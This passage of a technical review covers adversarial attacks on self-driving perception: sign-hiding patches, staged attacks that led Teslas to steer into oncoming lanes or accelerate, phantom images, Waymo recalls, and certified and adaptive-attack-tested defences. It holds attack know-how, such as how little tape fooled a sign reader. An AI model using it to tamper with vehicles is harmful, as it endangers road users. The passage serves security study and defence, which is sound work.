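Here $f^{\,i}_{HA}$ and $f^{\,i}_{AA}$ are the shares of frames in stretch $i$ in which a hiding attack and an appearing attack succeed, respectively. SysHA is the chance that a hiding attack succeeds in every stretch, and SysAA is the chance that an appearing attack succeeds in at least one stretch.

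Suppose a hiding attack and an appearing attack both have a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, so they are equally good when judged by frames. With $m=n=5$, the hiding attack succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. The appearing attack fails only if it fails in all five stretches, so it succeeds 96.9% of the time.

Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, but on a real approach the same print, sunlight and detector affect every stretch. In the extreme case, the attack works in all five stretches on half of the drives and in none on the other half, so hiding and appearing both succeed 50% of the time. If success in some stretches instead coincides with failure in others, hiding can fall to 0% and appearing can rise to 100%. At equal per-frame success rates, appearing is never harder than hiding, because an attack that works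 in every stretch also works in at least one. But the size of the gap depends on how the stretches are related, which nobody has measured on these cars.

The formulas also treat the average over frames as the chance of keeping the sign out of memory. If a car stores a sign only after several detections in a row, a single miss in the middle might be enough to keep it out, and SysHA would be too low.

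Hiding attacks are also less likely to succeed at low speed, because a slower car has more time to detect the sign. The memory tests show only that $t$ is at most one second. If $t$ is one second, the approach is 30 metres and the frame-level success rate is 90%, SysHA is 75% at 25 mph and 24% at 5 mph. Testing at 5 mph therefore made hiding attacks harder against the cars with memory, so the two perfect results against C2 are more worrying.

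The next table compares average frame rates with SysHA for printed stop signs. The researchers averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Frames hidden, detector it was computed for | SysHA | Frames hidden, six other detectors | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

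RP2 was weakest 5 to 10 metres from the sign, where it worked in only 10% of frames. Its SysHA is very sensitive to $t$. At 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is one second and almost zero if $t$ is a tenth of a second. Oddly, RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on the six detectors they weren't computed for. Perhaps one or two of those detectors missed the sign almost everywhere and raised the average.

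For appearing attacks, by contrast, the frame success rate understates how often the attack succeeds overall. SIB's appearing attack succeeded in far fewer frames than its hiding attack on the detector it was computed for, yet its SysAA was 87.6% on that detector and 64.2% on others. Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern, designed to work both near and far, raised RP2's average frame success rate by about 22% but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked at some distance nearly every time.

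SysHA suits a dashboard display better than automated braking. A car at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign 10 metres away will display it in time, so SysHA counts the attack as a failure. But if software controls the brakes, the car will cross the line because it needs 15 metres to stop. SysAdv therefore ignores those last metres, so the two measures can give different results for the same sign.

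### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

End-to-end models may have no separate tracker or sign memory, but other code often checks their output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs from a public CARLA competition without changing their code. They had access to each program's neural network and optimised their road patches against it alone.

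Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. With TCP, the result was the same in three trials, and a patch of random noise had no effect. The adversarial patch worked only when its design accounted for the simulator's lighting.

Patches meant to steer the car off course failed on the driving models TCP and NEAT, even though they misled the networks. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a path to the left, but the steering command barely changed. TCP compares the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. The rule alone made a steering attack impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. With NEAT, switching off a similar rule wasn't enough for the attack to succeed,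 probably because the controller that turns the path into steering commands also damped the error.

These tests used one stretch of road and one turn, so they show that simple rules in the code can block an attack but don't measure how often they do. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such rules can also cause mistakes in normal driving.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, found much more damage when they disturbed the cameras of two other programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, and left the lidar alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. The table shows the scores when simulated sound waves blurred the camera images:

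| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring one frame in 11 affects about two frames a second. This lowered Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles, so a system-level failure can happen without a long run of bad frames. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits risky actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit the controller with Interfuser's smaller losses. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

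All of these scores come from a single 1.1-kilometre route, and other results in the study are erratic. Under strong simulated electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 100 when one frame in 4 was distorted and 21.6 when only one in 11 was. The car's position when a distorted frame arrived probably mattered more than the number of distorted frames, and one route is too few to average out that effect.

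*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a SysAdv patch against stop-sign detection in a closed-loop simulation. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. It always stopped safely for a clean sign at 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, a car with an undefended detector missed more stops as speed rose. It still missed more than half of its stops at 40 km/h after the researchers partly matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the patch.

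Their outdoor test with a printed patch suggests the opposite. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the sign, because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. It hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in all frames from 8 to 4, and in 46% from 4 to 1. A car at 40 km/h takes 0.7 seconds to go from 20 to 12 metres, which is about 14 frames at the simulation's 20 frames per second. If the detector found the sign in most of those frames, the car would have started to stop under the three-frame rule before the patch took effect.

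## What has been shown on production cars and robotaxis

The best-known attacks on production cars date from 2019 and 2020. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. In McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a security team describes how tape on a speed-limit sign made a Tesla accelerate. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, made Teslas brake for pictures of a pedestrian and a stop sign. (An ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system.)

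The mildest result is a wrong display, such as a false speed limit on the dashboard. It is more serious when the car steers, brakes or accelerates wrongly. None of the three teams reported a crash.

| Test | System | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Lab, image on a screen | Tesla Model S 75, hardware 2.5, software 2018.6.1 | Wipers ran on a dry windscreen | Wrong action, but not a driving action |
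| Keen Lab, stickers on the road | Same car | Steered into the oncoming lane | Wrong control action |
| McAfee, taped sign | Tesla Model S and X from 2016, Mobileye EyeQ3 camera | Displayed 85 mph instead of 35 and began to accelerate | Wrong display and wrong control action |
| Nassi, projected pedestrian | Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5 | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph | Wrong control action |
| Nassi, stop sign in a video advertisement | Tesla Model X, hardware 3 | Stopped in the road | Wrong control action |
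| Nassi, projected road sign | Mobileye 630, a device that only warns the driver | False notification | Wrong display |

### Keen Lab's lane markings

Keen Lab had already broken into the Tesla's driving computer, which let them feed it test images and read the network's output. The finished attacks would also work on a car that nobody had broken into.

The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. On the road, this worked only with patches so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines, and that a network that recognises very faint lines might also accept false ones, so they tried adding false lines instead.

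Tencent Keen Security Lab got a Tesla with Autosteer switched on to drive into the lane for oncoming traffic by sticking a few small markings on the ground at an intersection. The car treated the markings as a continuation of its own lane and followed them. The lab attributes the error partly to the car's steering decisions, which relied only on the lane lines its cameras detected. With information about which side of the road was for oncoming traffic, the car could have rejected the false lane. The lab's paper doesn't give the number of trials or the car's speed, so it shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

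According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time". That is reasonable if the driver is attentive, but it doesn't address a driver who looks away, and the driver would have to notice the error while crossing an intersection.

The less dangerous wiper test targeted the neural network that Tesla uses to detect rain from camera images. Most cars use a simple optical sensor instead. The researchers treated the network as a black box and tested each candidate image on the car itself, which took at least a second per image. A digital perturbation that people could hardly see raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 out of 1. The pixel-level noise didn't work in the physical world, so they searched again using images on a screen in front of the car. Tesla said the result was neither a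 safety issue nor a security issue.

### McAfee's speed-limit sign

McAfee's researchers began with stickers that misled their own sign classifier, then showed the altered sign to the Teslas. The attack transferred almost immediately. They removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would fail, and it still worked with a single small piece of black tape. Many people who saw the sign didn't realise it had been altered.

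The Teslas could use a detected speed limit to set their cruise control. In the test, the car began to speed up towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. The effect seemed to occur only the first time the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever, so an attacker would have needed the driver to do this at the right moment.

About three months before publication, the researchers informed both companies. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras, though Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera. That camera didn't appear vulnerable, but McAfee describes the testing as very limited. By then, new Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras.

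The final version of this attack needed no computed pattern. A strip of dirt or a scratch in the same place might cause the same error, so the result is also evidence about natural perturbations.

### Phantom images

Nassi and colleagues used ordinary pictures. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla on cruise control braked. In another test, they played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, on a television with no real sign beside it. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

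The car mistook a flat picture for a real object. Its radar and ultrasonic sensors should have detected nothing where the pedestrian appeared to stand. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes even if only the camera detects an obstacle. An attacker has to mislead only one sensor if the system accepts a detection from either.

The team kept Tesla and Mobileye informed from May to October. Tesla responded, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver with their hands on the wheel. An attentive driver can cancel unnecessary braking, but perhaps not before a car close behind has to react.

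### What about current cars?

These results apply to old products. Tesla has since changed its cameras, computers and driving software, and none of the three teams tested a robotaxi. Newer tests on commercial cars produced milder results. In the tests of four cars from 2023 and 2024, altered signs changed what one car displayed, but the researchers didn't test its driving. The high-speed lidar tests used commercially available sensors, but a person drove the car. These tests don't show how a current Tesla, a Chinese car with city driver assistance or a robotaxi would respond to a pattern designed for it.

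In newer tests of ordinary driving in Belgium and Denmark, Teslas driving themselves could have difficulty with speed limits and road signs, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. One drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. The tests show that unaltered signs and roads still cause errors, but they can't show whether the cars have become harder to attack, because no attacker was involved.

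### Failures without an attacker

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is too poor to rely on.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency found that in these crashes, Tesla's FSD failed to detect that common conditions such as glare and airborne dust were impairing its view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

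In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and asked why a 2024 update had changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

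NHTSA is also asking whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards. A car that ignores doubtful detections is harder to stop with a projected image of a pedestrian, but it may also ignore a real pedestrian in fog. The agency has been less worried about unnecessary braking. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

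Waymo's robotaxis have more kinds of sensors and no driver, and their recorded failures are different. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software couldn't recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that some had driven past ramp-closure signs.

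Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer, and the problem returned. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California's motor-vehicle department barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips throughout the US and filed a new recall. It was still working on the remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

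A second recall, filed the same day, followed a crash in May. A robotaxi had stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The robotaxi needed to keep the officer's instruction in memory, as some cars do with a stop sign that is no longer visible, because better detection wouldn't have helped while the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

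A software update doesn't always fix a failure. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the change had worked, because most of the reported incidents occurred after it.

The Tesla and Waymo records show that natural conditions and unusual traffic arrangements cause system-level failures in products on public roads. They aren't enough to determine which system is safer, because they list failures without the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and because a camera-based car with a driver fails in different ways from a robotaxi. The evidence on adversarial patterns in production cars comes from staged tests.

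### Has anyone attacked a car on a public road?

In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". A year earlier, Tesla had said that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Keen Lab's research. Neither statement covers the years since. NHTSA's documents on the nine FSD crashes describe glare, fog and dust, and do not mention an attacker. None of these sources records a malicious use of an adversarial pattern, phantom image or false sensor signal on a public road.

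In 2023, activists in San Francisco used a cruder method, immobilising robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Like the boxes that stopped Autoware, the cones exploited cautious planning software, and using them required no knowledge of neural networks.

The lack of documented attacks is reasonable evidence that they aren't a common cause of serious crashes, but much weaker evidence that they never happen. In a hypothetical case where ten attacks have occurred and investigators have a 10% chance of recognising each one, they would miss all ten 35% of the time. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each one, they would miss all ten only 0.1% of the time.

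An investigator's chance of recognising an attack depends on the evidence it leaves. Tape may stay on a sign, but a projected image leaves nothing at the scene. The car's video might show the image, but the manufacturer would have to keep the recording and somebody would have to examine it. An attack that causes harmless braking would probably never appear in crash reports.

Even ordinary crashes can be hard to explain from the public records. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked police car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not independently confirmed that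 it was active, according to Digital Trends. A brief change to the car's camera image would be even harder to establish than whether FSD was on.

The lack of attacks also does not show that cars can resist them, since few people may have tried. Povolny, one of the McAfee researchers, told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to bother until cars were truly autonomous. That is less reassuring now that thousands of driverless taxis carry passengers.

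### Rules for attacks and rules for accidents

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, covers malicious acts. Where it applies, including in the European Union, a manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and must show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each type of vehicle. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and NHTSA can require a recall for a safety defect even if no attacker is involved.

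ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes the engineering work in more detail. Engineers identify what needs protecting, such as a correct speed limit, and how somebody could corrupt it. They rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack, which can depend on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment required. They use these ratings to estimate the risk, then decide how to treat it.

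ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a fault or an attack. A system's limitation, such as a camera's poor performance in low sun, may lead to dangerous behaviour under particular conditions. Engineers look for these conditions, reduce the risk and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cybersecurity threats. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

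The mark McAfee made with tape could fall under either standard, depending on its cause. If an attacker tapes the sign, it is a threat under ISO/SAE 21434, where it would rate as highly feasible because it takes little time and no special equipment. If dirt makes the same mark, it is a hazard under ISO 21448. In both cases, the camera records much the same image and the same weakness in the model causes the error.

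Assessing dirt and attacks separately makes sense because past frequency helps predict dirt but not attacks. Separating them makes less sense when engineers fix the model, because the security team may see the error as a perception problem while the safety team sees it as an attack.

It is also debatable whether a sticker on a public sign counts as a cyberattack on a car. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and the sticker touches none of them. But the regulation's list of example threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A laser aimed at a lidar closely matches that example. The sticker matches it less obviously, but manufacturers must also assess relevant risks that aren't on the list. A known way to make a car accelerate or enter the oncoming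 lane should count as a relevant risk, even if the attacker never touches the car.

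## Defences and what they guarantee

A driving model is robust to a set of changes if no change in the set makes its output wrong. For a model $m$ and an input $x$, let $A(x)$ be all the altered versions of $x$ that the claim covers, and $Y(x)$ the outputs that count as correct. The model is robust at $x$ when

$$m(x') \in Y(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in A(x).$$

$A(x)$ might contain every image within 8 grey levels of the original, or every copy of the original with one square patch covering 2% of the image. A model that is robust to the faint changes can still fail badly on the patched images. $Y(x)$ depends on the task, since a model may still detect the car ahead while misjudging its distance by 30 metres.

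Researchers report the share of test inputs at which a model is robust. Nobody can try every image in $A(x)$, so they can only bracket the true figure:

$$\text{share proved robust}\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\text{share that survives the attacks tried}.$$

Measurements tend to overestimate a model's robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Proofs can fail for images on which the model is safe, so they tend to underestimate robustness.

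### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train the model on attacks. For parameters $\theta$, loss $J$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation $\tau$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\tau\|_p\le\epsilon} J\big(m_\theta(x+\tau),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The attack has to be recomputed as the model changes; retraining on ten fixed universal perturbations left an ImageNet classifier vulnerable to new ones. Recomputing the attack slows training. For the end-to-end planner UniAD, one pass through the data takes a day, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model for three passes instead of repeating the original twenty.

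The module-wise method MA²T adds noise to the image and to the features that pass between UniAD's modules. It computes all the noise to raise the total loss, because attacks on each module's own loss can work against each other. Every 100 batches, it reweights the modules' losses so that none falls much faster than the others.

The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the reference path over three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

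| Planner | Training | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | Adversarial, images only | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | MA²T | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD | Adversarial, images only | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD | MA²T | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

MA²T raises UniAD's average error by 0.20 metres in ordinary driving and lowers it by about 0.7 metres under attack. It raises VAD's by 0.35 metres in ordinary driving and lowers it by at most 0.11 under attack, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 0.58. The defence would therefore lower the overall average error only if more than a fifth of driving took place under AutoAttack for UniAD, or more than three quarters for VAD. A safety engineer would care more about the worst errors than the average, but accidents also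 happen in ordinary driving.

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51 grey levels, which is easy to see.

In closed-loop CARLA tests, Zhang and colleagues added one universal perturbation to every camera image, and VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. They report a score of 35.4 with the MA²T defence in their results table but 26.9 in their text, so it is unclear whether the defence recovered most of the loss or very little of it. UniAD lost only 1.5 points under the attack, so the defence had little to recover.

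### Cleaning the input

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several such filters with adversarial training. They tested Supercombo, the network openpilot uses to plan and to estimate the distance to the car ahead, on recorded drives in which they altered the part of the image showing that car.

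Random noise hardly affected Supercombo. A strong gradient attack made a car less than 20 metres away appear 34 metres further off on average. The next table shows the average error under that attack, where a negative number means that the car appears too close:

| Defence | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| Median filter (each pixel takes the median of its neighbours) | 25.6 m | 2.2 m |
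| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m |
| Repair by an image-generating diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m |
| Adversarial training on four kinds of attack | 5.8 m | 1.5 m |

Random resizing prevents most of the error at close range, but it makes a car 70 metres away appear to be about 50 metres away, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model does well at both distances but takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 to 40 metres. The simpler filters take about 20 milliseconds, and adversarial training adds no delay once the model is deployed.

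Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8 on stop signs. A median filter raised the share of signs it found under random noise from 63% to 90%, but the share under RP2, a sticker attack, stayed at 84%. The gradient attack that was strongest against Supercombo did less damage here than random noise, and YOLOv8 still found 89% of the signs. An attack weaker than random noise was probably badly tuned for the task, so withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness.

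*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defends vision-language driving models by detecting attacks and responding in one of two ways. A network tries to reconstruct the camera image, and the system checks where the reconstruction fails. Errors concentrated in one region suggest an adversarial patch, which the system covers in grey. Errors spread over the whole image suggest faint noise. In that case, the system leaves the image unchanged and adds words to the model's prompt, chosen to make the prompt match the image better.

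NutVLM's gains are small. On Dolphins, the strongest whole-image attack lowered the average answer score from 45.0 to 40.9, and NutVLM raised it to 41.7. NutVLM gained 1.8 points on clean images, more than at any level of attack, so much of the benefit isn't resistance to attacks. MIDA's gains had the same problem. Against patches, NutVLM raised a different score from 52.5 to 56.3. The 4.89% improvement in the paper's abstract is the sum of the average gains in these two tests, 1.06 and 3.83 points, even though the two scores measure different things.

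NutVLM identified the type of input correctly in 72% of cases. With NutVLM, the driving model Dolphins processes 0.44 frames per second, or one every 2.3 seconds, although Peng and colleagues describe the defence's speed as high. Most of the delay comes from Dolphins itself, which processes 0.46 frames per second without the defence.

### Proofs against patches

Proofs are possible because a patch touches only part of the image.

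Voting is the older way to use this limit. The model classifies many small regions separately, and the most common label wins. If a patch can touch at most $k$ regions, it can take at most $k$ votes from the winner and give them to another label. A winner that leads by more than $2k$ votes is therefore safe, whatever the patch looks like. But small regions are hard to recognise, so accuracy on ordinary images suffers. The best earlier defence of this kind classified 54.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and was provably robust on 26.0% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), voting methods fail to certify any ImageNet image once the patch is 96 pixels wide.

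Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use masks, which work with any classifier:

1. Cover one area of the image at a time, classify each masked image, and output the label if they all agree.
2. If they don't, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place, and add every possible second mask. Output the minority label if all these images keep it.
3. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

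The proof requires two conditions. At least one mask must cover the whole patch, wherever it is, and the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch removes every attacked pixel, so the classifier's label under it is correct. Step 1 therefore can't output a wrong label, because at least one of the labels is right. Step 2 can't either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. Step 3 can't output a wrong majority label, because the correct label would then have been in the minority and would already have passed step 2.

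For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with six mask positions in each direction, PatchCleanser's masks have to be 64 pixels wide, so the classifier must cope with losing up to 16% of the picture. With a modern classifier, PatchCleanser's accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. It was provably robust on 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% against an 8% patch and 20.5% against a 25% patch. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was provably robust on 96.4% of images against a 2% patch.

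The ten-class result looks encouraging for road signs, which have far fewer than 1,000 classes. Speed-limit signs are harder, because a 30 and an 80 differ in one digit, and a mask that hides this digit makes a proof impossible. The patch is also small. In a picture cropped to a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, a patch covering 2% of the image is a square 11 centimetres across. Attackers have used several stickers at once, and splitting the area between two patches reduced the share of ImageNet images with a proof from 63.2% to 45.8% in a small sample. Each image took 0.67 seconds. Using fewer masks reduced this to 0.08 seconds, but only 44.3% of images then had a proof.

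Object detection is harder because an object may fill only a small part of the image. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, divide the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, hide each side of each line in turn, and run the detector on what remains. An object counts as found if the detector finds it in any of these 120 images or in the original. On everyday photographs, with a detector set to find 80% of objects when there is no attack, ObjectSeeker could guarantee detection of the following shares against a patch covering 1% of the image:

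| Position of the patch | Objects with a proof |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% |
| Anywhere, including on the object | 22.5% |

Stickers on a stop sign are in the last row. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 10 metres away fills only about 0.25% of a 1,280-by-720 image from a camera with a 90-degree view, so a 1% patch could cover it completely, and no defence can recover a sign that isn't visible. The guarantee also uses a loose definition of detection. A correctly labelled box only has to overlap some part of the object, but a planner needs to know where the whole object is. ObjectSeeker offers no protection against appearing attacks, because it keeps objects even if they appear in only one masked image.

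Some proofs guarantee only that an attack will raise an alarm, which is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the model misclassifies or labels differently under different masks. However, an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose. If a robotaxi responds by stopping, a sticker could immobilise it, as traffic cones did in San Francisco.

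PatchCleanser's proof also requires the correct label, which is available for test images but not for a new image on the road. The 62.1% therefore estimates how often the defence will hold, but the car can't check whether it holds for a particular sign. *MRCert* (2026) tries to provide certificates after deployment, including for images that already contain a patch.

### Cross-checks

A car can also compare what a model outputs with something else it knows. The checks differ in what has to agree, and an attack can pass any one of them:

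| What has to agree | Error the check can catch | Error that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Successive frames | A sign missed in scattered frames | A patch that works for several seconds |
| Different sensors | A projected pedestrian that lidar doesn't register | A solid object shaped to mislead both camera and lidar |
| Sensors and map | Lane markings that lead into the oncoming lane | A false temporary sign, which no map would list |
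| Measurements and physics | A parked car that jumps two metres sideways | A slow drift that a real car could make |

Checking detections against physics can reveal that an object isn't where it appears to be. A real sign 40 metres away should look a third wider after the car has driven 10 metres towards it, while a false sign at a fixed place in the image would stay the same size. But an altered stop sign is a real object located where it appears to be, so it passes this check even if the model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

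*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combines image filters with checks over time and between two cameras, one for medium and one for long range. The share of altered signs and lights that the system misread fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. A vote over five to seven frames helped most, but it delays the response to a changing traffic light by about 0.2 seconds. The camera check uses whichever camera's output has the higher confidence, so an attack that causes a high-confidence mistake defeats the check.

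### Attackers who know the defence

A filter that stops an existing patch may not stop the next one. An attacker who knows the filter $g$ can treat it as part of the model and search for

$$\max_{\tau\in A}\;J\big(m(g(x+\tau)),y\big).$$

If $g$ is random, the attacker averages over many random versions of it, as in expectation over transformation. If $g$ has no usable derivative, the attacker can replace it with a smooth substitute, as Sato and colleagues did with openpilot's steering controller. *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes that the first two defences against patches, both based on rules of thumb, were vulnerable to attackers who knew how the defences worked.

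Chen and colleagues evaluated the retrained models on stored attack images computed for other versions of the model, not on attacks computed against the retrained models themselves. The evaluation of NutVLM has the same gap. Peng and colleagues describe the main attack in their tests as adaptive, but it is adapted to driving models, not to NutVLM. An attacker who knew how NutVLM works could look for a patch that its network reconstructs well.

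Joshi and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose from 18.2% to 26.4% when the attack was aimed at their defence. Knowing the defence therefore restored more than two fifths of the reduction in success rate that the defence had achieved. They don't describe how the attack worked.

The evidence for MA²T is better. Zhang and colleagues tested it against attacks that recompute the gradients on the retrained model and so take the training into account. They also injected noise between the modules in three ways designed with MA²T in mind. Against the worst of these, MA²T cut UniAD's path error by 58%, or 3.49 metres, to about 2.5 metres. However, all three use the type of noise the model was trained on, and none uses a patch.

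PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker do not need this test because their proofs cover every attacker who stays within the stated patch size and number, though not one who uses a larger patch.

MarMot compares a model's steering angles for an image and its mirror image. If the model treats left and right alike, an attack that steers the car right in the original image will steer it left by the same amount in the mirror image, so MarMot will not detect the attack.

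### Does robustness to attacks help against shadows and rain?

A model trained against the worst changes in a set $A(x)$ can be expected to handle a milder natural change only if that change is also in $A(x)$, and a shadow usually isn't. Suppose training guarantees that changing each pixel by up to 2 grey levels moves the toy steering model's output by at most 1 degree. The absolute values of the model's weights then sum to at most 0.5 degrees per grey level. A shadow that darkens its pixels by 50 levels could move the output by up to 25 degrees if most of the weight lies in the shaded region.

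Adversarial training has had mixed effects on how well models handle natural perturbations. Zhang and colleagues tested MA²T on changed contrast, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of random noise, and the average path error was 0.15 metres lower than with other training methods. Several of these perturbations change the whole image slightly, much as an attack does. In the LanEvil tests, adversarial training made lane detectors less accurate on shadows and other illusions. The sign detector that Chen and colleagues trained on sticker attacks also got worse at handling random noise, finding 54.5% of stop signs compared with 63.1% before that training.

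However, training Supercombo on random noise alone cut its close-range error under the strong gradient attack from 34.5 to 7.4 metres. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiment, training on noise had barely helped. Part of the difference may come from reusing stored attack images, since almost any retraining changes a model enough to make old attacks less effective. Recomputing the attack on the noise-trained model would show whether it does.

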